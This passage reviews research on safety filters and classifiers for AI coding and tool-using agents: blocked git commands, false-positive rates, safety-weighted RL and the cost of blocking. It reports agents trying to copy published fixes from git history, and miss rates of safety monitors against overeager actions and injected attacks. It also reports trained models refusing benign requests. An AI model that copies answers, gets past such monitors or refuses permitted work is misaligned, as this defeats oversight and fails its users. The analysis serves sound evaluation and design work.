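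An evaluation can miss gaps in an agent's training if it blocks the same commands. Wang and colleagues used their sandbox to collect successful attempts by larger models, then trained a small model to imitate them, leaving reinforcement learning to future work. The small model's score on functional tests in SusVibes rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, but the evaluation also prohibited commands such as `git clone` and `pip download`, so it couldn't show whether the model lacked practice with them. The training attempts covered 300 of the 679 tasks, and none of those 300 could have required a blocked command.

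Screening tasks by how often a model solves them can drop tasks that need a blocked action. Du and colleagues ran a model four times on each of 21,681 candidate tasks and kept the 2,699 that it solved between one and three times. The model never solved 72.7% of the candidates. If the blocks were on during screening, any tasks that needed the project's history would be among those it never solved.

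In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reserve 20% of their sampling for tasks that the agent has never solved. They suspend tasks that keep failing and retry them later. This helps when the agent needs time to improve, but a task would still fail after every suspension if a fixed block prevented an action it needed.

Sorting failures by cause can also miss what an agent loses when a filter blocks a needed action. Du and colleagues sorted failed validation attempts partly by whether the agent edited the right file. An agent that couldn't read an old commit it needed might guess at a repair in that file, and the failure would then count as a poor patch in the right place.

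## Tests of language-model agents trained under restrictions

The developers described so far did not test what their agents lost by training without Git. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *SWE-Master*. They trained a coding agent that could not read a project's history, then measured its success with the restriction on and off. The agent did slightly worse with the restriction off. They attribute this to a lack of practice, but their figures give that explanation little support.

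### Two Git commands, blocked and then allowed

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, in two stages. They first used supervised training to teach it to imitate successful attempts by two larger models. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO with four rollouts per task and a reward for passing the tests.

In both stages, the environment blocked `git log` and `git show` because an agent can use them to find the published fix. The agent received a message to use a different command or tool. The network stayed open so that the agent could install packages.

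The researchers then tested both versions of the model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They also counted the runs in which the agent seemed to use Git to look for the answer.

| Model | Solved, Git history blocked | Solved, Git history allowed | Runs flagged for "git hacking" | Flagged runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
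| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Song and colleagues suggest that the agent had never learned to copy fixes, so its attempts to do so worked less well than ordinary debugging.

### A difference of 15 tasks

The drop from 61.4% to 58.4% is a drop from 307 solved tasks to 292. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

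$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{500} + \frac{0.584 \times 0.416}{500}} \approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 percentage points. The gap is therefore about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

Both results come from the same 500 tasks, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but it requires the number of tasks that changed in each direction, and the published table has only totals. If 38 tasks went from solved to unsolved and 23 went the other way, the standard error would be about 1.6 points and the evidence would be moderately strong. If more tasks changed in both directions, the evidence would be weaker. The agent's results do vary a lot between attempts, since one attempt per task solves 61.4% of the benchmark and eight attempts together solve 76.2%.

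The flagged runs also fit the explanation poorly. The agent solved 16 (57%) of the 28 tasks in which it seemed to look for the answer. At its usual rate of 61.4% it would have solved about 17, so failed copying probably accounts for only one or two of the 15 lost tasks. Its success rate was almost as low in the other 472 runs, where nobody had identified an attempt to copy. It solved 276 of those tasks, or 58.5%. This comparison is approximate because tasks that tempt an agent to look at the history may be unusually hard or easy.

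If the drop is real, it could have other causes. The output of `git log` can be long, and reading it uses turns and context that the agent needs for the repair. The agent may also have used the history badly for ordinary debugging, which would be a loss of legitimate skill, but the table doesn't count such uses. Or the sandboxes may not have contained the fixes, so even a well-practised agent would have found nothing to copy.

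The number of runs with copying attempts fell from 51 after supervised training to 28 after reinforcement learning. This difference of about 2.7 standard errors was clearer than the change in success rate, and it appeared even though the second model tended to work for more turns and so had more opportunities to try. The drop fits the earlier account of how an agent gives up refused commands. But the researchers didn't run reinforcement learning with Git allowed, so the refusals may not be the reason. An agent that gets better at repairing code may have less need to look for the answer.

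Even a large, reliable drop would be weak evidence of the harm an over-restrictive filter does, because the agent mainly missed practice at copying solutions, which its developers didn't want it to learn. Also, as with the developers' results described earlier, most of the benchmark's tasks don't require the project's history.

### Whether skills from pretraining survive

Unlike the agents in the games, a language model has already learned to use `git` and `rm` during pretraining, so blocking them for a few thousand rollouts might do little harm. This is the main reason to doubt that the results from games apply to coding agents.

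Some evidence supports this doubt. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. Both methods produced similar improvements on the new task, but scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost the same with GRPO and fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

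The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's behaviour on the new task. The researchers measured this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained model and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. KL divergence is zero if the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. Reinforcement learning usually moves a model less because it trains on outputs that the model already produces. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

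These results suggest that a skill can survive training that doesn't involve it. But when a filter blocks a command, the agent tries the command during training, and the failures make it less likely to use that command again. The unrelated benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used wouldn't detect this change.

The average divergence could miss it too. Suppose the original model chooses `rm` with a probability of 1% at some step, and training reduces this to 0.01%, with the other probabilities rising in proportion. The divergence at that step is

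$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999} \approx 0.036.$$

The command has become 100 times rarer, but the divergence is still small. It would be hard to notice when averaged over a long task with many other steps.

Agents can also lose abilities during reinforcement learning without any filter. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of agent task and kept the intermediate versions. For a search task, it tested 100 versions, saved every 5 training steps. In all five kinds of task, even the best version failed some tasks that another version had solved. On the search task, the gap between the best version and all versions combined widened during training. Part of this gap may come from unstable answers, because a question that the model only occasionally gets right has many chances to be counted as solved. The result still shows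 that the final version of an agent may lack abilities it had earlier.

Agents can lose an ability even while practising it constantly. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent on the same 160 tasks, each of which the untrained model could already solve at least once in four attempts. With two publicly available training systems, the reward rose to about 70% but didn't reliably stay there. A version with stricter rules for earning reward reached 74.5%, then started to collapse in its 42nd pass through the tasks as the agent produced badly formatted output. After further changes to the format checks and the training software, the reward reached 95.8%.

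If an agent performs worse at deletion after filtered training, that alone doesn't show that the filter caused the decline. The agent might have lost some of that skill in an unfiltered run too, or it might still produce the right command but in a format that the software rejects.

A model can also know a command without being able to use it well during a long task. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified before Song and colleagues trained it, and 57.8% after the supervised stage. It had seen a lot of code in pretraining but still had to learn when to search, edit and test. Models probably also have to learn how to decide which folder is safe to delete. The image-zoom experiments described earlier also suggest that knowing a tool isn't enough, since training without the tool had much less effect on the model that could already use it well.

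### Does reinforcement learning add skills or make existing ones reliable?

How much an agent loses by not practising an action depends on what it would have learned from practice. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a trained model does better on a single attempt but the original model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts, training has mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

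*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on reasoning tasks, the trained models' reasoning paths were already among those the original models could produce. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but learning from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

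If the same holds for shell commands, an agent trained under a ban on `rm` could usually still write the right deletion command, but it would not learn to do so more reliably. For example, it might handle a stale build folder correctly in 30% of attempts, as it did before training, when practice could have raised this to 90%. The narrowing effect could also make the agent use an already rare command even less often.

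*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a different result for agents that use tools. It varies the number of attempts and the number of times the agent can interact with its environment. The trained agent's lead over the original model grew with the number of attempts. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to combine steps in ways the original model can't, and that both views are right for different kinds of task.

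On this account, a filter could harm an agent's learning of procedures more than its learning of single commands. A model may know each command in a `git bisect` search from pretraining but not how to carry out the whole search. It must choose a reliable test, interpret each result, skip versions that don't build and return the project to its original state. Blocking any necessary step would prevent the agent from practising the whole procedure.

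### Training that rewards refusal

Three studies measured ordinary tool use before and after training that gives heavy weight to safety. The training rewarded the agent for refusing harmful requests or asking for confirmation. No filter intercepted the agent's calls, so the studies do not test action filters, but they do show whether training an agent to avoid harmful actions can also make it avoid harmless ones.

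The training set in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 2,000 harmful examples, 235 sensitive ones and 118 benign ones (5% of the total). The researchers used GRPO with a reward based on four checklists, which cover which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user.

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sha, Tian and colleagues rewarded agents for carrying out benign requests, refusing malicious ones and asking for confirmation of sensitive ones. When an agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user answered yes or no at random.

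In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a refusal tool and trained them to make a plan, check its safety if necessary, and then act or refuse. A language model compared pairs of attempts at the same task and chose the safer and more appropriate one. The reward also favoured correct formatting and short responses.

The table shows scores on harmless tasks. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. The studies use different versions of it, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

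| Study | Model | Test on harmless tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loye and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BFCL | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| | Qwen3-14B | BFCL | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | BFCL | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| Sha and colleagues | 7B model | BFCL | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| | 7B model | BFCL-Live | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| | 14B model | BFCL | 95.5% | 67.3% |
| | 14B model | BFCL-Live | 74.8% | 42.2% |
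| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Task completion | 90% | 84% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL v3, multi-turn | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Task completion | 44% | 85% |
| | Phi-4 | Task completion | 78% | 91% |

Sha and colleagues report the largest losses, although they write in their abstract that the agents preserved strong utility. The 14B model lost 28.2 points on BFCL and 32.6 on BFCL-Live, but rose from 75.0% to 94.6% on the researchers' own test of useful behaviour. That test may have been closer to the training tasks, which required a particular format for tool calls and confirmation requests. The BFCL losses could therefore come from new formatting habits, excessive caution or a real loss of skill. Caution alone can have a large effect, since a safety prompt with no extra training reduced the 14B model's BFCL score to 59.3%.

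The losses in *RUBAS* were small considering how few benign examples it used. *RUBAS* also tested a simple rule that, on harmful requests, rewarded the agent only if it refused and called no tools. With this rule, GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 68.4% to 0.0% on BFCL and produced repetitive text or failed to call tools. It also fell to 0.0% when a separate safety model supplied the reward. Both failures recurred in two further training runs. On the two Qwen models, these simpler rewards preserved tool use about as well as the checklists did.

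Rewarding helpfulness protected some ordinary tool use. Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 points lower on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, when the helpfulness checklist was removed from its training. Removing the checklist for tool inputs lowered the score by 3.8 points, although the model's average safety score rose. Rewarding correct inputs can evidently teach a model to use its tools properly as well as safely.

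In one *RUBAS* example, a user asked the agent to clear unnecessary files without saying which ones. Most of the agents trained by other methods deleted files immediately, while the *RUBAS* agent asked for confirmation. Asking is sensible when the request is ambiguous, but an agent that also asks before deleting an obvious build folder would interrupt ordinary work. The BFCL score doesn't measure how often the agent asks unnecessarily.

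In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the results depended on each model's initial behaviour. Phi-4 refused 43% of benign requests in one test before training and 19% afterwards, but it also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's refusal rate for benign requests rose from 13% to 23%. Its large gain in task completion probably came partly from shorter reasoning, because its average output per turn on benign tasks fell from 1,172 tokens to 262.

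Training in all three studies can reward harmless uses of a tool, even if such examples are rare, whereas training under a fixed filter never rewards a successful use of the blocked action. The scores in the table therefore can't serve as estimates of how much a filter impairs learning, which could be more or less than they suggest.

### An experiment that would isolate the cost

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the filter on and one with it off, then test each copy both with and without the filter. The Snake experiments used this design but counted only wins. For a coding agent, the test needs tasks that depend on the actions the filter blocks.

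Some tasks could contain a stale build folder that the agent must delete before the tests will pass. Others could require a library that the agent must download from a server inside the sandbox. A third kind could use a project with a fault that is hard to find without `git bisect` and a commit history that ends before the published fix. Each task needs a matching version that the agent can solve without the blocked action. If the agent trained under the filter does worse on both versions, the filter has affected its general performance as well as its skill with the blocked action.

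Let $S(\text{training}, \text{test})$ be the success rate on tasks that need a blocked action, with the filter either on or off in each phase. The cost of missing practice is

$$S(\text{off}, \text{off}) - S(\text{on}, \text{off}),$$

because both agents can use every action during the test. The cost of blocking actions for an agent that already knows how to use them is

$$S(\text{off}, \text{off}) - S(\text{off}, \text{on}).$$

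With the filter on during the test, comparing the two agents shows whether training under the filter helped one of them find permitted alternatives.

The researchers should also test the starting model without the filter. Suppose it solves 30% of the deletion tasks, the agent trained without a filter solves 60%, and the agent trained with one solves 35%. The filter has then reduced the success rate after training by 25 percentage points, even though the agent trained with it is better at deletion than the starting model. If that agent solved only 20%, it would have lost some of the skill it had from pretraining. This comparison would address the doubt about language models much more directly than a test on unrelated benchmarks.

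Besides success rates, researchers should record how often each agent tries the blocked action and how often it makes a harmful mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. An agent that never tries to delete anything needs different training from one that tries but chooses the wrong target. Both agents can make these mistakes safely in a disposable sandbox.

A third agent could train under a more permissive filter, such as one that allows deletion only inside build folders. If this agent performed as well as the one trained without a filter, developers could allow the needed practice and keep protection elsewhere. All three agents would need the same number of rollouts and several training runs each, because both Liu and colleagues and Loye and colleagues saw training fail for reasons unrelated to a filter.

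*SWE-Master* is the closest of the studies above, but it includes no matching agent trained with Git history available, so it can't show how much the lack of practice reduces performance. Its test was also too small to reliably detect a 3-point difference. At a success rate of around 60%, that would take about 4,200 independent tasks per condition for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer than 400 per condition would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, and a difference that large is more plausible if every task requires an action that the agent has never practised.

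## False positives measured on agents already trained

Isolating the effect of missing practice requires several training runs. Testing a filter on a finished agent takes much less compute, and several groups have done it. These tests measure how often a realistic filter blocks safe actions and how many tasks the agent then fails. They can't measure what an agent fails to learn, because the model's weights don't change. In the notation of the proposed experiment, they come closest to measuring $S(\text{off}, \text{off}) - S(\text{off}, \text{on})$, the performance lost when a filter blocks an agent that already knows what to do.

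### A filter without write permissions

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a filter that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The filter allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and every check runs without an error. They proved that the program enforces these conditions exactly, but the proof doesn't cover whether the policy is sensible.

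They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. One, DTap, contains ordinary tasks and prompt-injection attacks in areas such as travel and finance. In their read-only DTap deployment, the agent could read the customer's own records and public data, but it had no permission to change anything and no way to get it during the task.

| DTap domain | Ordinary tasks solved, no filter | Ordinary tasks solved, filter on | Direct attacks that succeeded, no filter | Direct attacks that succeeded, filter on |
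|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| File system | 22.2% | 3.0% | No such tasks | No such tasks |
| All | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

Telecom tasks rarely require the agent to change a record, so the filter stopped most attacks there without interfering with legitimate work. In travel, the filter kept the agent from booking anything, whether for an attacker or for the customer.

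Booking a trip that the customer asked for is safe and legitimate, so blocking it is a false positive in the sense used here. But the deployment's policy required the block, so better detection would not have prevented it.

In every ordinary medical task, the filter blocked the agent from registering the patient, and most of the agent's later calls failed because the patient had no record. These failures account for 992 of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents solved without the filter and failed with it. In another 810, the filter first blocked some other change that the agent had no permission or approval to make, such as a booking, a trade or an email. Outside the medical domain, the filter reduced success on ordinary tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%.

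The filter also refuses any call whose effects it can't determine. In the file-system tests, this rule blocked 2,728 general shell commands. A coding agent does much of its work through the shell, so it could do little under the same rule.

Blocks under this policy were also a poor sign of an attack. Sankar and colleagues checked what agents did without the filter in the six non-medical domains. Agents made a call that the filter would have blocked in 76.2% of attempts at ordinary tasks and 72.6% of attempts under attack.

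### The same filter when the agent can meet its conditions

The other benchmark, τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), has 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, in which a language model plays the customer. The researchers turned the companies' written policies into 45 rules covering 43 tools.

| Condition | Tasks solved on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| No filter | 72.7% |
| Filter, bare denials | 68.9% |
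| Filter, denials with a reason | 70.9% |

The drop to 68.9% is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the drop to 70.9% isn't (p = 0.21).

The filter hindered agents much less here because the benchmark requires them to follow the companies' policies, so a correct solution seldom needs a call that the filter forbids. An agent that forgets a step can usually go back and do it, for example by looking up the order or asking the customer to confirm. In most DTap domains, however, the correct solution was itself a forbidden call, and the agent could do nothing to make it permissible.

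With reasons given, the remaining drop in success on τ²-bench came from the shop, where the rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. Success rose slightly for the airline and the telecom company. In four further runs of one model on the benchmark's official test tasks, success in the shop fell from 86.9% to 75.0%.

One possible cause is a rule that let the agent modify each order only once, which was stricter than the shop's own policy. This rule and a telecom rule that was also stricter than policy were the only reason for 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls. The benchmark's policy would have allowed those calls, so they are fairly clear false positives. The researchers didn't repeat the test without the two rules, so the share of the loss due to these rules is unknown.

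A filter can also reduce the number of tasks agents solve without measurably improving safety. With Progent, the least-privilege policy language, the same models solved 66.9% of the tasks, 5.8 percentage points less than without a filter. They broke the Lean rules in 2.6% of attempts, compared with 2.0% without a filter, a difference that could be due to chance. This measure favours the Lean filter because it counts violations of that filter's own rules.

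### What a reason adds to a denial

A bare denial showed the agent only that the call had not run. The fuller version included the rule the call had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

Giving a reason for a refusal made agents less likely to repeat the same call. After a refusal without a reason, 30% of next attempts at the action were the same call, which the filter refused again. With a reason, this fell to 22%, and the total number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents were also more likely to meet the missing requirement and then carry out the action, doing so for 9.1% of refused actions with a reason and 5.5% without (p = 0.02).

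Agents solved about three-quarters of the tasks in which they recovered from a denial, whether or not the denial came with a reason. They solved only about 35% of the tasks in which they didn't recover from one. Giving a reason therefore seems to help by making recovery more common. But recovery was still rare, and the overall gain of two percentage points over denials without a reason could be chance (p = 0.13).

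The largest model scored 71.2% when denials came with reasons and 75.9% when they came without. The difference is probably noise, because each task ran only once per condition and the simulated customer behaved differently each time. The model solved 43 tasks only when denials came without reasons. In 35 of those tasks, the agent in the other condition met no denials, so it never received a reason.

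A reason for a denial can help only if the agent has something to fix. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy denials by what the agent should have done instead.

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool of its own instead of one belonging to the customer | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the same call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
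| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy ruled the action out | 153 |

For the 252 calls with wrong values, the researchers also used Lean to search for a similar call that the policy would allow. It found one for 88 of them, most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. A filter could suggest such a correction instead of just refusing the call. The search ran only after the tests had finished, so its effect on task success is unknown.

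### Two stages in Claude Code's classifier

A learned classifier makes a different kind of mistake, because it must judge whether an action fits the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, a model outputs only "block" or "allow", with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it outputs "block", the model processes the same information again in the second stage, this time reasoning before it decides.

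| | False positives on 10,000 real calls by employees | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. The 8.5% and 0.4% are the rates used earlier to estimate how false positives would weaken the learning signal.

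The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions, so the full system is not simply a more permissive filter. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

Some false positives depend on the classifier's input, which includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls, which missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

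Many calls, namely file reads, searches and edits inside the project, never reach the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include these. If they do, the false-positive rate for shell commands and network requests must be higher than 0.4%.

Fixed rules can also refuse a call before it reaches the classifier, and these refusals don't appear in the classifier's error rate. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid recursive deletion in their settings.

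### After a mistaken denial

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead.

Anthropic says that a false positive requires only a single retry and that the agent usually finds another way. This is plausible for most coding work, but Anthropic doesn't report task success rates with and without the classifier. If only one command can complete the task and the classifier denies it three times in a row, an unattended agent's session ends.

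In August 2026, Anthropic published further tests that measured only missed harms. In one, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

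Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate, so the 0.4% describes an older version. Strengthening a classifier against attacks may make it block more safe actions too. One change adds blocks that a user's request can't override, for example on sending code or secrets to an outside service. Other changes could reduce false positives. For example, the classifier now receives the state of the Git repository before a command such as `git reset --hard`, so it can check whether the command would discard uncommitted work.

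Customer reports don't fill this gap. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts contained a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the count includes both correct and mistaken denials. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 safe gated calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. The figure is therefore compatible with most of Gusto's denials being either correct or mistaken.

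### Safe actions that look dangerous

False positives tend to involve the tools that developers most want to control. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge tool calls before they run, then sorted its errors on a set of fixed tests. Of its 307 false positives, 134 (43.6%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools. Another 79 were cases where the agent had encountered something suspicious, such as an injected instruction, and handled it safely. In 64 cases, the model mistook clumsy work, such as inefficient planning, for a safety problem.

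The 43.6% is a share of StepGuard's errors, not the share of harmless uses that it blocks. It is still striking, because the training data included harmless uses of similar tools, added to keep the model from treating a tool's name as a sign of danger. If such a model filtered an agent's actions during training, its errors would probably be more like those of a fixed rule than like random noise.

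The same study measures how a small change in strictness can affect task success. A guard trained with standard GRPO recognised unsafe actions better than safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then kept the same agent but changed the guard's training to give more weight to whichever kind of action it was judging less accurately.

| | Standard GRPO | Rebalanced GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe cases judged correctly | 75.3% | 78.4% |
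| Unsafe cases judged correctly | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Tasks solved, AgentDojo | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Tasks solved, AgentDyn | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | 9.0% | 9.3% |

On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that mix ordinary tasks with prompt injections, the agent's task success rate was at least five percentage points higher, while attacks succeeded only slightly more often. The researchers repeated the evaluation but didn't train several guards with each method, so some of the difference may come from the particular training run.

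How much a guard reduces an agent's performance also depends heavily on the tasks. With the rebalanced StepGuard, the agent did about as well on AgentDojo as it did unguarded (90.7% against 89.7%). On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark built around requests for crimes such as fraud, its completion rate fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. A stricter guard, ShieldAgent, lowered the agent's score by 4.4 points on AgentDojo and 52.2 on the harmless AgentHarm tasks. These tasks may look more like the harmful ones, which would make them harder for any guard to classify correctly.

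### When a block ends the task

If an agent can't recover from a block, task completion should fall roughly in line with the false-positive rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with simulated household robots in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They gave 300 safe instructions to an agent that used GPT-4o to plan the robot's actions, and counted each instruction the guardrail stopped as a false positive.

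The last column of the table below is a simple estimate that assumes every blocked task fails and the agent completes the others at its unguarded rate of 64.77%.

| Guardrail | Safe instructions blocked | Tasks completed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.77% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 3.36% | 63.76% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan and an image | 11.71% | 57.86% | 57.2% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan and an image | 19.40% | 50.50% | 52.2% |
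| Llama Guard, checking the plan | 21.67% | 53.00% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan | 31.10% | 45.82% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.00% | 11.33% | 5.8% |

The estimate is within about two and a half points of the measured completion rate for every guardrail except RoboSafe, with which the agent completed more tasks than expected. This may be because RoboSafe can propose a corrected action after a block. With a second planning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboSafe blocked 74.92% of safe instructions and the agent completed 20.74% of its tasks.

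RoboSafe's strictness did help prevent harm. In tests with harmful instructions disguised to get past safety measures, RoboSafe reduced the share that ended in actual harm from 47.74% to 5.75%, while AgentSpec reduced it only to 35.55%.

EMBGuard blocked many more safe instructions than Llama Guard for almost no extra protection. Llama Guard, which read only the text of the instruction, blocked 2.68% of safe instructions and left a harm rate of 20.10%. EMBGuard, which read the text of the plan, blocked 31.10% and left a harm rate of 19.62%.

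With the same guardrail, checking the detailed plan raised more false alarms than checking the instruction. Llama Guard's false positive rate rose from 2.68% to 21.67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the action verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. A command filter has a similar problem, since `rm -rf build/` looks dangerous on its own even when it is a step in a harmless-sounding task such as "fix the failing test".

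### Why the rates can't be ranked

These percentages answer different questions, even where the studies use similar names for them.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Tasks | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, Anthropic | Harmless tool calls | Employees' real coding work | A block on a harmless call |
| 10%, Vorwerck | Session transcripts | Gusto's own work | Nothing; it counts all denials |
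| 76.2%, Sankar and colleagues | Attempts at ordinary tasks | Six DTap domains, read-only | At least one call that the policy would stop |
| 43.6%, Zheng and colleagues | The guard's false positives | Fixed safety tests | A harmless use of a sensitive tool judged unsafe |
| 91.00%, Wang and colleagues | Safe instructions | Simulated household chores | A stop at any point in the task |

False-positive rates can differ considerably just because they count different units. Anthropic's 0.4% per call could be about as disruptive as AgentSpec's 3.36% per instruction, even though the figure is much lower. If errors are independent, a task with nine gated calls has a 3.5% chance of at least one false positive at Anthropic's rate.

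The choice of tasks can affect the false-positive rate even more. The rate was 19.8% in the stress test described earlier, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks. That is about 50 times Anthropic's figure for everyday calls, but both figures can be accurate because the tasks differ.

The studies also use different standards for what makes an action safe. The Lean filter stopped an agent from modifying an order a second time, which the filter's policy prohibited but the shop's allowed. Anthropic's classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A tester who considered a reasonable clean-up step part of the job would count some of the classifier's blocks as false positives, and so report a higher rate for the same decisions.

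## Arguments over how strict a training filter should be

How strict a filter should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is as well as on the false-positive rate, and much of the disagreement is about those harms. A filter that wrongly blocks 5% of safe calls may be far too strict for an agent that edits throwaway files, yet too loose for one that could break into another company's servers.

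### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a proposed action has a probability $p$ of causing harm. Let $H$ be the cost of that harm and $C$ the cost of blocking a safe action. Allowing the action costs $pH$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)C$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the filter should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. With $H = 10$, the threshold is 9.1%.

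A low blocking threshold can be right even when most blocks are false positives. Suppose each of 10,000 calls has a 0.2% chance of causing a harm with a loss of 1,000, and blocking a safe call has a loss of 1. Allowing every call leads to 20 harms on average, for a total loss of 20,000. Blocking every call stops about 9,980 safe ones, so 99.8% of the blocks are false positives, but the total loss is only about 9,980.

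That calculation sets $C$ at 1, which might represent a wasted turn and a retry. During training, a block can also deprive the agent of practice. If the lost practice is worth another 49, $C$ is 50 and the threshold rises to 4.8%. Blocking the same 10,000 calls would then lose 499,000 worth of turns and practice and prevent only 20,000 worth of harm. A developer who leaves lost practice out of $C$ will make the filter too strict.

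The value of lost practice isn't the same for every call, because one more random block costs almost nothing, while a fixed rule can cost the agent a whole skill. For a fixed rule, it makes more sense to count the skill once, with a value $K$, and let $C$ stand for the immediate cost only. A rule that covers $N$ calls is then worth having if

$$NpH > N(1-p)C + K.$$

With the numbers above, the ban is justified only if the value of the skill is less than 10,020, or about the damage from ten harms. If an agent without the practice would cause eleven more harms of that size after release, the ban does more damage than it prevents. A partial ban that allows practice on 1,000 of the calls might teach most of the skill at a tenth of the risk.

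### Strict filters and harm to third parties

The developer benefits from a well-trained agent, but other people may bear the losses when one of its actions does damage outside the sandbox. A developer who counts only its own losses will set $H$ too low. This is probably the best argument for strict filters, and the events of 2026 made it much less hypothetical.

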